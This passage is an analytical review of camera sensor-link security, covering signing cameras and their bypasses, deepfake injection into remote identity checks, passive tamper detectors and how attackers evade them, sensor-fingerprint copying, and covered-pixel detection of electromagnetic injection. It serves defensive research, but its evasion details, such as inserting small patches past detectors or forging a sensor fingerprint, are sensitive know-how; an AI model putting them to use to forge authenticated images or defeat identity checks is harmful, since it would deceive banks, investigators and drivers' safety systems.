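Support for IDE is still developing. Linux added the basic infrastructure in version 6.19. Synopsys sells PCIe controllers with IDE mainly for data centres, but has a version certified for cars. Phones and small cameras usually have the accelerator on the same chip as the ISP, so there is no PCIe link between the two to protect.

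### Cameras that sign their pictures

A camera can sign the finished picture file so that anyone can check it after it leaves the device. The main standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The camera writes a manifest, which records how the picture was made and includes a hash of the pixels, and signs it with a private key. If someone edits the picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest.

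The signature proves which device signed the pixels, but not where the device got them. In Jang's example, an owner gets a phone to sign generated video by using an adapter that converts HDMI, the standard connection for screens, into CSI-2. Shops sell such adapters. Jang reports no test of this on a phone, and the attacker would also have to make the adapter respond to the phone's commands as the original sensor does.

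Jang's proposal, Signing Right Away, combines an authenticated and encrypted sensor link with a trusted execution environment that processes and signs the picture. The private key never leaves this environment. The manifest would also record that the sensor had proved its identity, so a viewer could distinguish a protected capture from an ordinary signed file. The path through the ISP needs more work. The encrypted stream reaches the trusted environment "from the ISP", but an ISP can't process encrypted pixels, so the device would have to decrypt them first and then protect the ISP as well.

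Only a small part of this design exists. Jang put a programmable chip between a Sony camera and a Raspberry Pi to calculate authentication tags, but the wire from the sensor to the chip was unprotected. The Raspberry Pi's receiver didn't support the packet types that CSI-2 sets aside for custom data, so Jang disguised the tags as an unused image format. The sensor handshake, the encryption, the trusted execution environment and the C2PA signature are stages in a development plan.

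The prototype needed about 10 million clock cycles per frame, so 30 frames per second would have required at least 300 MHz, faster than the chip could run. This result doesn't support Jang's general conclusion that programmable chips can't do this work in real time. At 10 bits per pixel, a 1,920 × 1,232 frame contains about 185,000 AES blocks, so the prototype spent about 54 cycles on each. A circuit that completes one of AES's ten rounds per cycle would need about 11 cycles per block, so it could process the same video at roughly 60 MHz.

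Jang cites a similar existing product, Truepic's Foresight, which signs photos using the trusted environment and secure ISP in Qualcomm's phone chips. Liu and colleagues object that such systems don't stop an attacker from replacing the sensor. As far as they knew in 2024, only some Apple devices authenticated their sensors.

### How signing cameras have failed

The security company ElcomSoft announced that it had broken Canon's image authentication in November 2010 and Nikon's in April 2011. According to Jang, it extracted the private signing keys from the camera's firmware in both cases. Anyone with such a key can sign any picture on an ordinary computer.

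In August 2025, Nikon added C2PA signatures to its Z6III camera in firmware version 2.00. About a week later, a user called Adam Horshack found a way to bypass them, this time without a stolen key, and described it in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025).

The camera has a multiple-exposure function that blends several pictures into one, and the first can be a raw file already on the memory card. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains that the file could come from a camera with no C2PA support. Horshack blended such a file with a black picture. In the "Add" mode, each pixel is in principle

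signed picture = foreign picture + 0

so the result looks like the foreign picture but has the Nikon's valid signature. The cryptography worked correctly. The mistake was to let the camera sign a picture that included data from outside its own sensor. Running the same function inside a trusted execution environment would not have helped.

Nikon had suspended the service by 5 September, according to the notice in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon later revoked every certificate it had issued since the launch. The revocation removed proof of origin from genuine pictures as well as forgeries.

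Even then, many people could have accepted Horshack's pictures as authentic. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the available verification tools did not check for revoked certificates by default. The pictures failed verification only when Horshack turned that check on. He asked the developers of one tool to make it the default.

### Why a photographed screen passes

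An attacker can play a fake video on a good monitor and record it with a genuine camera, and the camera will pass every cryptographic check. This requires no stolen key or software flaw.

| Check | Why it passes |
|---|---|
| Sensor's identity | The sensor is genuine |
| Authentication tag | Nobody changed the data on the link |
| Frame counter | The frames are new, even if the video on the screen is old |
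| Trusted execution environment | Approved software processed the frames |
| Signature on the file | The device signed what its sensor recorded |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ProvCam would sign such a recording. For future work, they suggest adding a depth camera, estimating depth with a flash, or looking for traces that a screen leaves in the video.

How much this gap matters depends on the device. A stranger would struggle to keep a monitor in front of a moving car's camera, but a phone's owner can put one in front of the phone's camera at home and try as many times as they like.

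### False faces in remote identity checks

Banks and government services that open accounts online often compare an applicant's selfie video with an identity document. An impostor can hold a mask or screen in front of the camera (a presentation attack) or bypass the camera and insert a video into the data path (an injection attack). In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta of CLR Labs says that good detection of screens encourages attackers to bypass the camera.

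The easiest tool is a virtual camera, a program that appears to other software as a real camera. It can play a recording or, as *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes, replace the impostor's face with the victim's in live video. The false face can then follow instructions such as "turn your head". Biometric Update's *Video injection attacks* also describes USB capture sticks, which have no lens but take video from another device. The operating system recognises them as standard USB cameras.

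NIST published its final rules on this in July 2025. Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, distinguish between what identity services must do and what they should do:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Use technical controls to increase confidence that a genuine sensor produced the media, such as detecting virtual cameras | Required |
| Analyse all submitted media for signs of forgery | Required |
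| Send data only over authenticated, protected channels | Required |
| In sessions with a human agent, ask for random movements | Required |
| Authenticate the sensor or verify the state of the device | Recommended |
| Look for traces of known deepfake tools | Recommended |

A service could meet the first requirement by searching for virtual camera software, but that search would miss a USB capture stick. Authenticating the sensor would stop the stick, though NIST only recommends it. The NIST guidelines (Temoshok et al.) require that fewer than 7% of presentation attacks succeed. For forged media, the service must measure and document how many fakes its software misses, but the guidelines set no maximum.

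The European standards body CEN published a test specification for injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099, in November 2024 (*Biometric data injection attack detection*, 2024). The specification separates the attack method from the attack instrument (NHIMG, *CEN/TS 18099 exposes the biometric injection validation gap*). A virtual camera is a method of delivering false data, and a deepfake face is an instrument. A system can stop an attack by detecting either, so a test with only one virtual camera and one poor deepfake would reveal little about other combinations.

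The specification's scope, as given in the Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), excludes presentation attacks and the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements. A product can therefore pass without anyone assessing how well its camera protects a key.

CEN/TS 18099 was still the main published specification for testing injection attack detection in 2026. The US laboratory iBeta began testing products against it in June, up to its third level, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). An international standard based on CEN/TS 18099, ISO/IEC 25456, is due in 2027. A separate European standard for identity services, ETSI 119 461, already requires injection testing, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*.

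Experts from the European Association for Biometrics think rules are unlikely to require cameras to prove their identity cryptographically soon, although it is technically possible. Many webcams and built-in cameras lack this feature, so a strict rule would exclude the people who own them. For now, most services have to look for signs of injection in the software and the video.

### How Face ID protects its sensor data

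Apple controls the sensor, the processor and the software in its phones, so Face ID can use protections that a bank can't expect from an unknown webcam. According to Apple's platform security guide of January 2026, the camera projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face to make a depth map, and also takes a flat infrared image. It signs a sequence of these images and maps and sends them to the Secure Enclave, an isolated processor with its own operating system.

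The camera also randomly varies the order of the flat images and depth maps, and projects a dot pattern specific to the device. Apple says these measures counter both digital and physical fakes. An old recording would probably have the wrong order, and a recording from another phone would probably have the wrong pattern. A video on a flat screen would lack the depth of a real face.

Face ID images remain protected while the neural network processes them. In chips from the A11 to the A13, the neural network hardware for Face ID sits inside the Secure Enclave, whose software controls an IOMMU that limits the memory this hardware can reach. From the A14 onwards, the phone's main neural engine processes the images in a secure mode. A hardware controller resets the engine whenever it switches between ordinary and secure tasks, and a separate circuit encrypts and authenticates the memory the engine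 uses.

Apple's guide doesn't name the signature algorithm for Face ID or give success rates for injection attacks, so outsiders can't use it to judge how strong the link is. The guide is more specific about the built-in Touch ID fingerprint sensor. In the factory, each sensor and its Secure Enclave receive a random shared key that no other pair has. The two use this key to agree on session keys, and the main processor forwards the encrypted fingerprint data but can't read it.

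The guide describes these protections for Apple's own biometric checks, not for ordinary video that an app takes from the front camera. A bank's app can use Face ID to check whether the phone's registered user is present, but this doesn't prove that the user is the person on a passport. To establish that, the bank needs pictures of the face, and it can't get them from Face ID because that data stays in the Secure Enclave.

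## Passive checks on the incoming stream

A passive check examines the data that reach the processor for signs of tampering. It uses no secret key and sends nothing to the sensor, so a manufacturer can often add one to cameras already in use with a software update. However, an attacker can study the same data and try to imitate the properties the check tests for.

Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance what value an ordinary pixel should have, because it changes with the light, the objects in view and any movement. Covered pixels are the exception, so their detector relies on them. A passive check has to test something more general, such as whether frames arrive in order, whether the scene changes gradually, or whether the noise fits the sensor.

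### Frame numbers, timestamps and missing lines

The checks that need the fewest resources use information the receiver already has. For example, the processor is configured for a set number of lines per frame, so it can check that each frame has that many. When Jiang and colleagues attacked a Raspberry Pi by radio, a raw file that should have been 384,000 bytes was only 380,928. At 800 bytes per line, nearly four lines of data were missing, which a line count would have revealed.

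Counting checksum errors would probably have exposed the Ritsumeikan attack too. If its roughly 80 marked lines per frame arrived with wrong checksums, a camera running at 30 frames per second would have produced about 2,400 errors a second. At the error rate OmniVision's engineers considered, a healthy link has a few an hour. Counting works whether the receiver keeps or discards damaged lines, as long as the software reads the error count.

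Counting checksum errors does not detect an interposer that rebuilds each line with a correct checksum. The rainbow stripes that Zhang and colleagues produced also corrupt the raw data without triggering an alarm.

Ethernet cameras provide more to check. In GigE Vision, a common protocol for industrial cameras, each frame begins with a packet containing the frame's number, timestamp, width and height. The standard doesn't require the receiver to check that frame numbers increase. Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, note that one camera maker's default software doesn't check them, while a MATLAB toolbox reports an error if someone replays old frames.

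An even simpler check is to read the camera's name. *Virtual camera detection* covers 2,812 sessions in which someone fed false video to an identity service. The name revealed the virtual camera software in 734 sessions (26%). In the others, it was missing, disguised or uninformative.

### False stop signs in a test car

Peri and Wool also ran one of the most detailed tests of passive checks on a camera link. They assumed an attacker who wants to stop a car to rob it and has already broken into another computer on the car's Ethernet network. The test car was a Kia Niro whose front camera sent uncompressed frames of 1,936 × 1,216 pixels. Each frame took 263 packets, each carrying four or five rows of pixels.

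They inserted false stop signs and red lights in three ways:

- **Full frame.** The attacker orders the camera to stop, sends prepared frames in its place, and then restarts it.
- **Stripe.** The camera keeps running. The attacker sends a few false packets with the right frame number just ahead of the genuine ones, which replaces a horizontal strip of the picture.
- **Patch.** The attacker takes a strip from the previous genuine frame, adds only the sign, and sends it in the same way.

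Peri and Wool built four detectors that use the protocol data and three that use the picture. They first demonstrated the detectors against a basic attacker who repeatedly sent the same full-frame picture of a stop sign.

| Detector | Reason for an alarm | Result against the basic attacker | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant settings | Image size or colour format changes | No alarm | Copy the camera's settings once |
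| Frame number | Numbers jump | Alarm only at the end, plus a false alarm after packet loss | Continue the real numbering |
| Timestamp | Interval between timestamps is wrong | Alarm at the start and end | Continue the real timestamps |
| Timestamp rate | Timestamps disagree with an external clock | Alarm | Send frames at the real rate |
| Frame difference | Two frames are almost identical | Alarm throughout | Add the sign to genuine, changing frames |
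| Colour histogram | Colours change abruptly | Alarm at the start and end | Change only a small area |
| Optical flow | Points in one frame have no good match in the next | Alarm at the start and end | Change only a small area |

Together, the detectors easily caught this attacker. Stripes and patches avoid all four protocol detectors because the genuine packet with the frame's number, timestamp and size still arrives. However, the camera's own packets arrive after the false ones, so the receiver gets two packets with the same number. None of the seven detectors looks for these duplicates, and there would be no duplicates if the attacker could block the camera's packets.

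Peri and Wool then tested the histogram and optical flow detectors on 10,000 pairs of consecutive frames from their own daytime drives and 100,000 pairs from BDD100K, a public collection of driving videos with more varied weather and light. They altered only the second frame in each pair.

| Inserted image | Colour histogram | Optical flow |
|---|---|---|
| Full frame | Few errors, and none for stop signs on their own drives | Few errors |
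| Stripe | Acceptable | Very poor |
| Patch | Like guessing on BDD100K; partly effective for stop signs on their own drives | Like guessing on BDD100K |

The perfect result for full-frame stop signs held at any threshold from 0.35 to 0.45. For red lights, however, the share of missed attacks fell below 1% only when the false alarm rate exceeded 5%, or an average of one false alarm per second at 20 frames per second.

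The histogram detector's formula explains why smaller insertions get through. The detector sorts the pixels of each frame into 3,000 groups by hue and saturation, and calculates the distance

D = √(1 − Σ √(pₖqₖ))

where *pₖ* and *qₖ* are the shares of pixels in group *k* in the two frames. *D* is 0 if the colours are identical and 1 if the frames have none in common. If the rest of the scene stays the same, replacing a fraction *f* of the pixels cannot raise *D* above √*f*. A stop sign needed a stripe of 135 rows, or 11% of the frame, which limits *D* to 0.33. That is just below the thresholds that worked perfectly for full frames. A square patch 135 pixels wide covers 0.8% of the frame and limits *D* to 0.09. To catch it, the designer would have to set the threshold so low that ordinary driving would often trigger an alarm.

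These detectors also react only when the picture changes. Once the false sign is in both frames of a pair, the difference mostly disappears, so requiring several suspicious frames in a row would miss the attack. The system has to act on a single alarm or at least remember it. That alarm could still come soon enough, because Peri and Wool estimate that the car must see the sign for 2.6 to 5.3 seconds before it stops.

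They concluded that a slightly more careful attacker can evade passive detectors quite easily, and then developed an active defence that randomly varies the width of each frame.

Jiang and colleagues tried a similar colour comparison on the purple bands from *GlitchHiker*. They converted images to CIE Lab, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see, and calculated the colour difference between images. They tested six groups, each with 30 normal and 30 attacked images. In one group, the difference averaged 1.12 for normal images and reached 3.97 under attack.

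This shows that the bands are measurable, but comparing an average with a maximum may overstate the separation. The paper gives no threshold, false alarm rate or missed attack rate. The normal values varied only with the camera and its surroundings, so the test doesn't show how the detector would perform with a car turning a corner.

### The colour pattern and noise of a raw frame

Raw frames allow a more direct check for lost lines. If the values in a 2 × 2 Bayer block are

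p q
r s

and *q* and *r* are green, then |*q* − *r*| is usually smaller than |*p* − *s*| in smooth, coloured areas. Losing one line moves the green pixels to *p* and *s*, and the smaller difference moves with them. By averaging over many blocks, the processor can find the row where the pattern flips.

The check has little information to use in grey areas of the image, and it misses the loss of an even number of neighbouring lines, which only a line count reveals. No error rates appear to have been published for this check, so its value on real scenes is unknown.

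Noise provides another test. Light arrives as individual photons at random intervals, so the noise in a raw frame grows with brightness. In a smooth patch with average value *μ*, the variance is approximately

σ² = aμ + b

where *a* depends on the sensor's amplification and *b* comes from its electronics. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ISPCloak*, show that real photographs follow this pattern, while AI-generated images have about the same noise at every brightness. A processor could measure *σ²* and *μ* in many smooth patches and compare them with the values expected at the camera's current settings.

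That check would catch someone who pastes a downloaded picture into the raw stream, but not an attacker who knows the sensor, since *RAWild* (2026) describes noise models that researchers have calibrated to match real raw frames.

### The sensor's noise fingerprint

General noise statistics are similar for all sensors of one model. The fixed pattern of slightly uneven pixels, which makes it risky to derive secret keys from a sensor, is unique to each one. The usual model is

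I = I₀(1 + K) + noise

where *I* is the recorded picture, *I₀* is the picture a perfect sensor would record, and *K* holds one small number per pixel. A pixel with *K* = 0.01 reads 1% too high. Geradts (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack*, explains how examiners estimate *K* and test for it:

1. They remove the noise from each of several pictures with a filter *F* and keep the remainder, *W* = *I* − *F*(*I*).
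2. They combine the remainders, giving bright areas more weight because the pattern is stronger there: K̂ = Σ WᵢIᵢ / Σ Iᵢ².
3. For a new picture, they calculate *W* again and correlate it with K̂ × *I* at every possible offset.

If the picture came from the same sensor, the correlation has a sharp peak where the two patterns line up. The score, called peak-to-correlation energy, is the squared height of the peak divided by the average squared correlation elsewhere. Examiners usually accept a match at a score of a few tens or more.

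*Addressing Deepfake Issue in Selfie banking through camera based authentication* (2025) applies the test to false video, with a threshold of 50. A natural picture from a laptop's camera scored 101.6 against that camera's fingerprint, and a deepfake made with a different camera scored almost zero. A deepfake made from a picture taken by the same laptop scored 45.4 and failed only narrowly, probably because much of the original pattern survived the editing.

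A small patch is even harder to check. The score is roughly proportional to the number of pixels, so if a full frame from the 8-megapixel Sony sensor scored 10,000, an 80 × 80 patch of it would score about 8. That is too low to tell reliably whether the patch has the fingerprint. *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (2020) describes how examiners locate forgeries by comparing a picture with the fingerprint region by region, but this works better for large regions.

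Conditions on an edge device are also less favourable than in a forensic laboratory. *Camera Fingerprint Extraction via Spatial Domain Averaged Frames* (2019) notes that fine scene detail can distort the fingerprint estimate. *Forensic Camera Identification* (2024) cites concerns that the test is less reliable at some exposure settings, which a security camera changes automatically between day and night.

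An attacker can also copy the fingerprint. Estimating it requires only video from the camera, not physical access, as *Towards Seamless Authentication for Zoom-Based Online Teaching and Meeting* (2020) notes. The attacker then adds the pattern to another picture:

forged picture = I(1 + αK̂)

where *α* sets the strength. Geradts tested this in 100 trials with simulated sensors, estimating each fingerprint from only 10 pictures. Before the change, the pictures scored about zero. Afterwards they all reached the chosen threshold of 60, although the pixels had typically changed by only about 0.1% of full brightness.

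Examiners can sometimes expose a copied fingerprint with the triangle test. A fingerprint estimated from particular pictures also picks up some of their other noise, which links the forgery to each of them. In Geradts's simulation, the test caught every forgery at a false alarm rate of 5%, and 99% at 1%. But the examiner needs the pictures that the attacker used. An interposer can record frames from the link and never publish them, so the device would have no pictures to compare against. Replaying a recording from the genuine sensor is easier than forging a fingerprint, because every frame already contains the right pattern.

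### Learned detectors and attackers who know about them

A designer can train a neural network to distinguish normal frames from attacked ones, instead of choosing a property such as colour or noise to check. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated car with three cameras. Its network compares overlapping views and consecutive frames, then labels the input as normal or as one of three attacks: blur, coloured bands from radio interference, or added ghost objects. It labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly. The network has 1.1 million parameters and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics card.

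The perfect score is weak evidence that the network can detect unfamiliar attacks, because it was trained and tested on the same three types, though on different simulated routes. Sahu and colleagues also tried a method that looks for unusual data without learning particular attacks. It classified only 40% of the samples correctly and mistook more than 99% of normal images for attacked ones.

They assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and argue that evading it would require extremely precise sound or radio signals. This is reasonable for interference from outside the camera, but it doesn't cover the ghost objects, which are changes to digital pixels that an interposer can control exactly. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), which examines network packets instead of pictures, also assumes an attacker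 unaware of its detectors.

AD² also operates on processed images. No one seems to have published a test of a learned detector on raw frames from a sensor link against an attacker who knows how the detector works. Until someone does, high scores like these are evidence only that the detectors work against attackers who don't adapt.

A mathematical result shows how much better training could help. Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, considers any detector that sees only the finished image. If *P* is the distribution of genuine images and *Q* is a distribution the attacker can produce, then

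largest guaranteed gap = min TV(P, Q)

The gap is the share of genuine images the detector accepts minus the share of attacked images it accepts. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The minimum is over all the image distributions the attacker can produce. If it is 0.1, a detector that accepts 99% of genuine images must also accept at least 89% of the best attacked ones, however large its network or good its training data.

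Yao studied AI-generated pictures, not sensor links, but replay is a clear example of the same limit. A raw frame that the sensor recorded yesterday is genuine, so a detector cannot identify it as old from its pixels alone. The detector needs other information, such as the time or the current camera settings.

Many detectors fail well before they reach this limit because they reveal too much information. Yao shows that an attacker who can see a detector's numerical score can train a copy of the detector and use it to design an attack. This matters for devices that people can buy and test at home. A device should therefore report at most whether a frame passed.

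### Where passive checks are useful

Combining checks forces an attacker to satisfy all of them in real time, but their false alarms also add up. If seven independent detectors each flag 1% of genuine frames, together they flag 6.8%. A designer should start with the checks that rarely fail on a healthy camera, such as line counts and checksum errors, and use colour or motion only as supporting evidence.

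These checks are good at finding faults. A loose connector, a failing sensor or nearby radio interference can cause missing lines or damaged data, and the model should not rely on the resulting frames, whether or not the damage was deliberate. The checks also stop crude attacks, such as a frozen picture or a replay with old frame numbers. Such attacks may be common, because many attackers will use a ready-made tool without adjusting it to the camera.

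Passive checks are most worthwhile on devices that people already own. An old camera with no key or security circuits can't compute authentication tags, but its processor may still be able to count and log errors. Manufacturers could also use error logs from thousands of such devices to start looking for tampering.

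## Detecting electromagnetic injection with covered pixels and reference wires

A covered pixel should give almost the same reading in every frame. A sudden jump must originate in the circuit, because nothing in the scene can affect the reading. The optically black pixels that help set the black level can therefore also reveal electromagnetic injection.

This check can expose an attack that cryptography misses. The rainbow stripes that Zhang and colleagues produced in 2025 would probably leave authentication tags valid. But the covered pixels share rows and circuits with the other pixels, so the interference should disturb them too. Ren and colleagues suggested this check for CCD cameras but did not measure how well it works. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a working detector for the more common CMOS sensors.

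### Setting the threshold

In its simplest form, the detector raises an alarm when the reading *K* of a covered pixel exceeds a threshold *θ*. Without an attack, *K* is pure noise, and *N(x)* is the probability that the noise is no higher than *x*. If an attack adds *δ* to the reading, the pixel stays below the threshold with probability *N(θ − δ)*. An attacker who has to alter *r* rows escapes only if this happens in every one of them. If the noise in each row is independent,

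Pr(no alarm) = N(θ − δ)ʳ

The paper's formula for the threshold contains a mistake. It sets *θ* = *N*⁻¹(*ε*), where *ε* is a small tolerance such as 0.01. Only 1% of genuine readings fall below that level, so the other 99% would trigger an alarm. A false alarm rate of *ε* per reading requires

θ = N⁻¹(1 − ε)

The mistake does not affect the experimental results, because Zhang and colleagues took those thresholds from recorded frames.

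Checking many rows also causes more false alarms. One of the tested sensors has 1,944 rows. If the device flags a frame whenever any row exceeds the threshold, a false alarm rate of 1% per row would make it flag nearly every genuine frame. Flagging only 1% of genuine frames requires a rate of about 5 in a million per row.

A threshold that high lets some weak attacks through. The example below assumes one covered pixel per row and an attack on 80 rows. The noise is normally distributed with a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 1.5, close to the measured values.

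| Threshold | False alarms per row | False alarms per frame | Attacks missed if δ = 3 | Attacks missed if δ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | 1% | Nearly 100% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 22.6 | 5 in a million | 1% | 53% | Almost none |

With the higher threshold and a shift of 3, each row escapes detection with probability 0.992, so all 80 rows escape with probability 0.992⁸⁰, or about one half. This probability falls exponentially with the number of rows, but 80 rows are not enough when the probability for each row is so close to 1. The weakness is minor in practice. Even a shift of 6 would barely change the picture on a scale that runs to 1,023, and the detector would almost always catch it if the covered pixels shift as much as the others.

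### The experiment on four sensors

Most commercial sensors don't let users read the covered pixels, so Zhang and colleagues made substitutes by covering ordinary pixels with opaque material and recording their raw values. They connected each sensor to a Raspberry Pi and transmitted interference from a nearby antenna. They varied the signal's frequency, strength, duration, distance and angle, used cables from 16 centimetres to 1 metre long, and used a water bath to keep the sensor at temperatures from 14 to 50 °C.

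| Covered pixels, average over all frames | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 16.1 | 18.3 |
| Mean | 15.9 | 23.8 |
| Standard deviation | 1.5 | 40.4 |
| Highest value | 50.5 | 679.8 |

Under attack, most covered pixels changed only slightly, while a few jumped by hundreds, so the model in which interference adds the same *δ* everywhere fits poorly. Interference also made some readings unusually low, which an upper threshold would miss. The standard deviation responds to changes in both directions, and it was the best single score. It would not change if every covered pixel shifted by the same amount, so a designer should monitor the mean as well.

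The table below gives the results for the standard deviation. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked frame scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. It would be 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

| Sensor | Covered pixels used | Area under the curve | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OV5647 | 16 × 1,944 | 0.996 | 0.027 |
| IMX219 | 16 × 2,464 | 0.980 | 0.042 |
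| IMX708 | 4 × 2,592 | 0.992 | 0.009 |
| IMX378 | 4 × 3,040 | 0.991 | 0.012 |

Two of the sensors had equal error rates below 0.027, the figure the abstract gives as the lowest. Each sensor needed its own threshold, from 3.0 for the OV5647 to 5.8 for the IMX708, so a manufacturer would have to calibrate the detector for every sensor model.

A simpler rule that flags a frame if any covered pixel reads above a fixed limit did as well on the OV5647, with an equal error rate of 0.025. The limit was 21.69, which is puzzling because the highest value in a genuine frame averaged 50.5. Perhaps that average comes from fully covered frames, whose brightest pixels usually lay outside the 16 columns in the test. In a product, one permanently bright pixel in those columns would trigger the rule in every frame, so the manufacturer would have to find and exclude such pixels.

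The simple rule's error rate rose to 0.108 with one covered column instead of 16, and was 0.084 with 16 columns but only 1% of the rows. There is little reason to use fewer pixels, because the detector takes 0.000135 seconds per frame on a Raspberry Pi, about 0.4% of the time available at 30 frames per second.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a neural network that made no errors, even with one covered column. It took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per frame, which is too slow for live video. The perfect score may also be too optimistic, because they cut 90 pictures into 9,000 slices and appear to have divided the slices, not the pictures, between training and testing. The network could then have been tested on slices of the same attacked pictures it had seen in training.

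### Weak signals

The covered pixels reacted even when the signal was so weak that the coloured stripes were barely visible. When the antenna was 20 centimetres away, the stripes disappeared and the covered pixels returned to normal. Zhang and colleagues consider this correct, since an attack with no practical effect should not raise an alarm.

However, they judged the effect by whether stripes were visible, not by whether a model still gave the right answer. In *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021) added barely noticeable noise that, in one setting, cut the share of frames in which software could read a barcode to 1%. Someone would need to repeat the test at 20 centimetres with an object detector to show that the model is safe when the covered pixels detect nothing.

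### From the laboratory to a product

Covering ordinary pixels is a reasonable way to test the idea, since built-in covered pixels differ from them only in having a light shield. But the sensor may handle the values from built-in covered pixels differently after reading them. Some sensors use these values to correct the black level on the chip and never send them to the processor. The correction might also remove part of the disturbance or spread it into the picture.

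Zhang and colleagues propose that the manufacturer either build the check into the camera's firmware, which would report only the result, or release an update that lets other software read the covered pixels. They write that a leading image sensor manufacturer and a vendor in Asia confirmed that this was feasible, but they name neither.

The experiments did not vary the camera's exposure time or gain (signal amplification). At night a camera increases both, which also increases the noise in the covered pixels. A threshold chosen in daylight could then cause constant false alarms, so the device would need a different threshold for each setting. A car camera must also work in temperatures well outside the tested range.

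Zhang and colleagues compared their detector with machine-learning classifiers but not with simpler checks, such as line counts or checksum errors. Some of the attacks made the receiver lose whole lines, as in the radio attack by Jiang and colleagues, and a line count would detect that. The share of attacks that only the covered pixels can reveal is therefore unknown.

### Errors over many frames

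The equal error rate of 0.027 applies to a single frame. Zhang and colleagues calculate the probability that an attack would escape detection for a full second, or 30 frames, as

0.027³⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁴⁸

This multiplication is valid only if each frame is an independent trial. A steady signal from a fixed antenna affects successive frames in much the same way, so an attack that escapes detection in one frame will probably escape in the next. In the extreme case, 2.7% of attack set-ups would escape in every frame and the rest in none, so the probability of escaping for a full second would be 2.7%, the same as for a single frame. An attacker with the same model of camera could also search for one of those set-ups beforehand, if the camera's software reveals when the detector raises an alarm.

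Some of the missed frames may have come from signals too weak to affect the picture, which would make the real risk lower, but the paper doesn't break down the misses by signal strength.

The same problem affects false alarms, which occur about 0.8 times a second at this threshold. Zhang and colleagues use the same calculation to argue that 30 in a row are practically impossible, and suggest a majority vote over several frames to suppress isolated ones. But a nearby motor or radio transmitter could disturb the covered pixels for minutes at a time, and the detector would flag this real but unintentional interference as an attack.

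A manufacturer would want far fewer false alarms. One a day is one in about 2.6 million frames, and confirming a rate that low would take weeks of recording in real vehicles or buildings.

### Attacks that leave the covered pixels alone

The check works only if the attacker cannot disturb the picture without disturbing the covered pixels. An interposer receives every pixel value as a number, so it can easily replace the picture and pass on the covered pixels unchanged. A false sensor can generate its own covered pixels, with random values around 16 that look like ordinary noise. A recording from the genuine sensor already contains correct covered pixels.

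Authentication tags can close this gap if the sensor sends the covered pixels with the frame and computes the tag over both. An interposer then cannot alter the frame without invalidating the tag, and radio interference inside the sensor still shows up in the covered pixels. If the sensor runs the check itself, it must also authenticate the result, or an interposer could change "attack" to "normal".

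With a CCD sensor, even an attacker using radio signals may be able to avoid the covered pixels. Ren and colleagues could place a pattern at chosen positions in the picture, and a signal timed that precisely could pause while each covered pixel was read out. Avoiding the covered pixels is harder with the CMOS sensors that Zhang and colleagues tested, because the interference affected whole rows and, due to the rolling shutter, neighbouring rows too. Zhang and colleagues say that CCD sensors would need separate tests.

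### Reference wires

A device can also look for interference with a piece of wire. A reference conductor runs close to the vulnerable circuit but isn't connected to the sensing element, so it picks up radio signals and nothing else. Researchers proposed this in 2013 for pacemakers and similar implants, some of which already have a radio antenna that can do the job. The device compares the present strength of the signal on the wire with its strength in a quiet place:

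contamination level = RMS(now) / RMS(quiet)

RMS, or root mean square, measures a signal's average strength. In the researchers' open-air tests, false signals with an RMS of 2.1 or higher could stop a pacemaker from pacing. A device that raised an alarm at 1.5, for example, would have some margin before the interference became dangerous.

A reference wire detects interference near the camera even when it doesn't affect the image. A phone call next to a security camera, or the camera's own Wi-Fi, could therefore cause a false alarm. The wire can also miss a real attack, because every wire responds more strongly to some frequencies than others. This can happen if the reference wire is insensitive at frequencies where the camera cable is sensitive.

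*Transduction Shield* (Tu, Tida and colleagues, 2021) raises two further objections. The device needs extra circuits to receive and process radio signals, and these may be more complex than the sensor they protect. The signal on the wire also predicts the measurement error poorly, because the sensor's amplifiers distort the interference before it affects the reading.

### Duplicate circuits

Tu and colleagues proposed adding a duplicate of the whole sensor circuit that cannot sense. The duplicate has the same layout, components and wire lengths as the original, shares its power supply and sits as close to it as possible. A plain resistor or a microphone sealed with glue may replace the sensing element. Interference should then cause nearly the same error in both circuits.

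The duplicate normally gives a fixed value *b*. If its output *d* moves away from *b* by more than a threshold, the device raises an alarm. It can also correct the real sensor's reading *s′*:

corrected reading = s′ − p(d − b)

The factor *p* compensates for small differences between the two circuits and is normally 1.

They tested the idea on a microphone and a load cell, a sensor that measures force. The load cell's duplicate circuit had normal noise of about ±30 millivolts, and they set the alarm threshold at 250 millivolts.

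| Test | Error before correction | Error after correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load cell, largest error at any frequency | 10.39 V | 1.07 V | 90% |
| Load cell, largest error at any signal strength | 10.2 V | 0.84 V | 92% |
| Microphone, injected tone | 0.424 | 0.055 | 87% |
| Microphone, injected noise | 0.128 | 0.029 | 77% |
| Microphone, injected voice | 0.140 | 0.027 | 81% |

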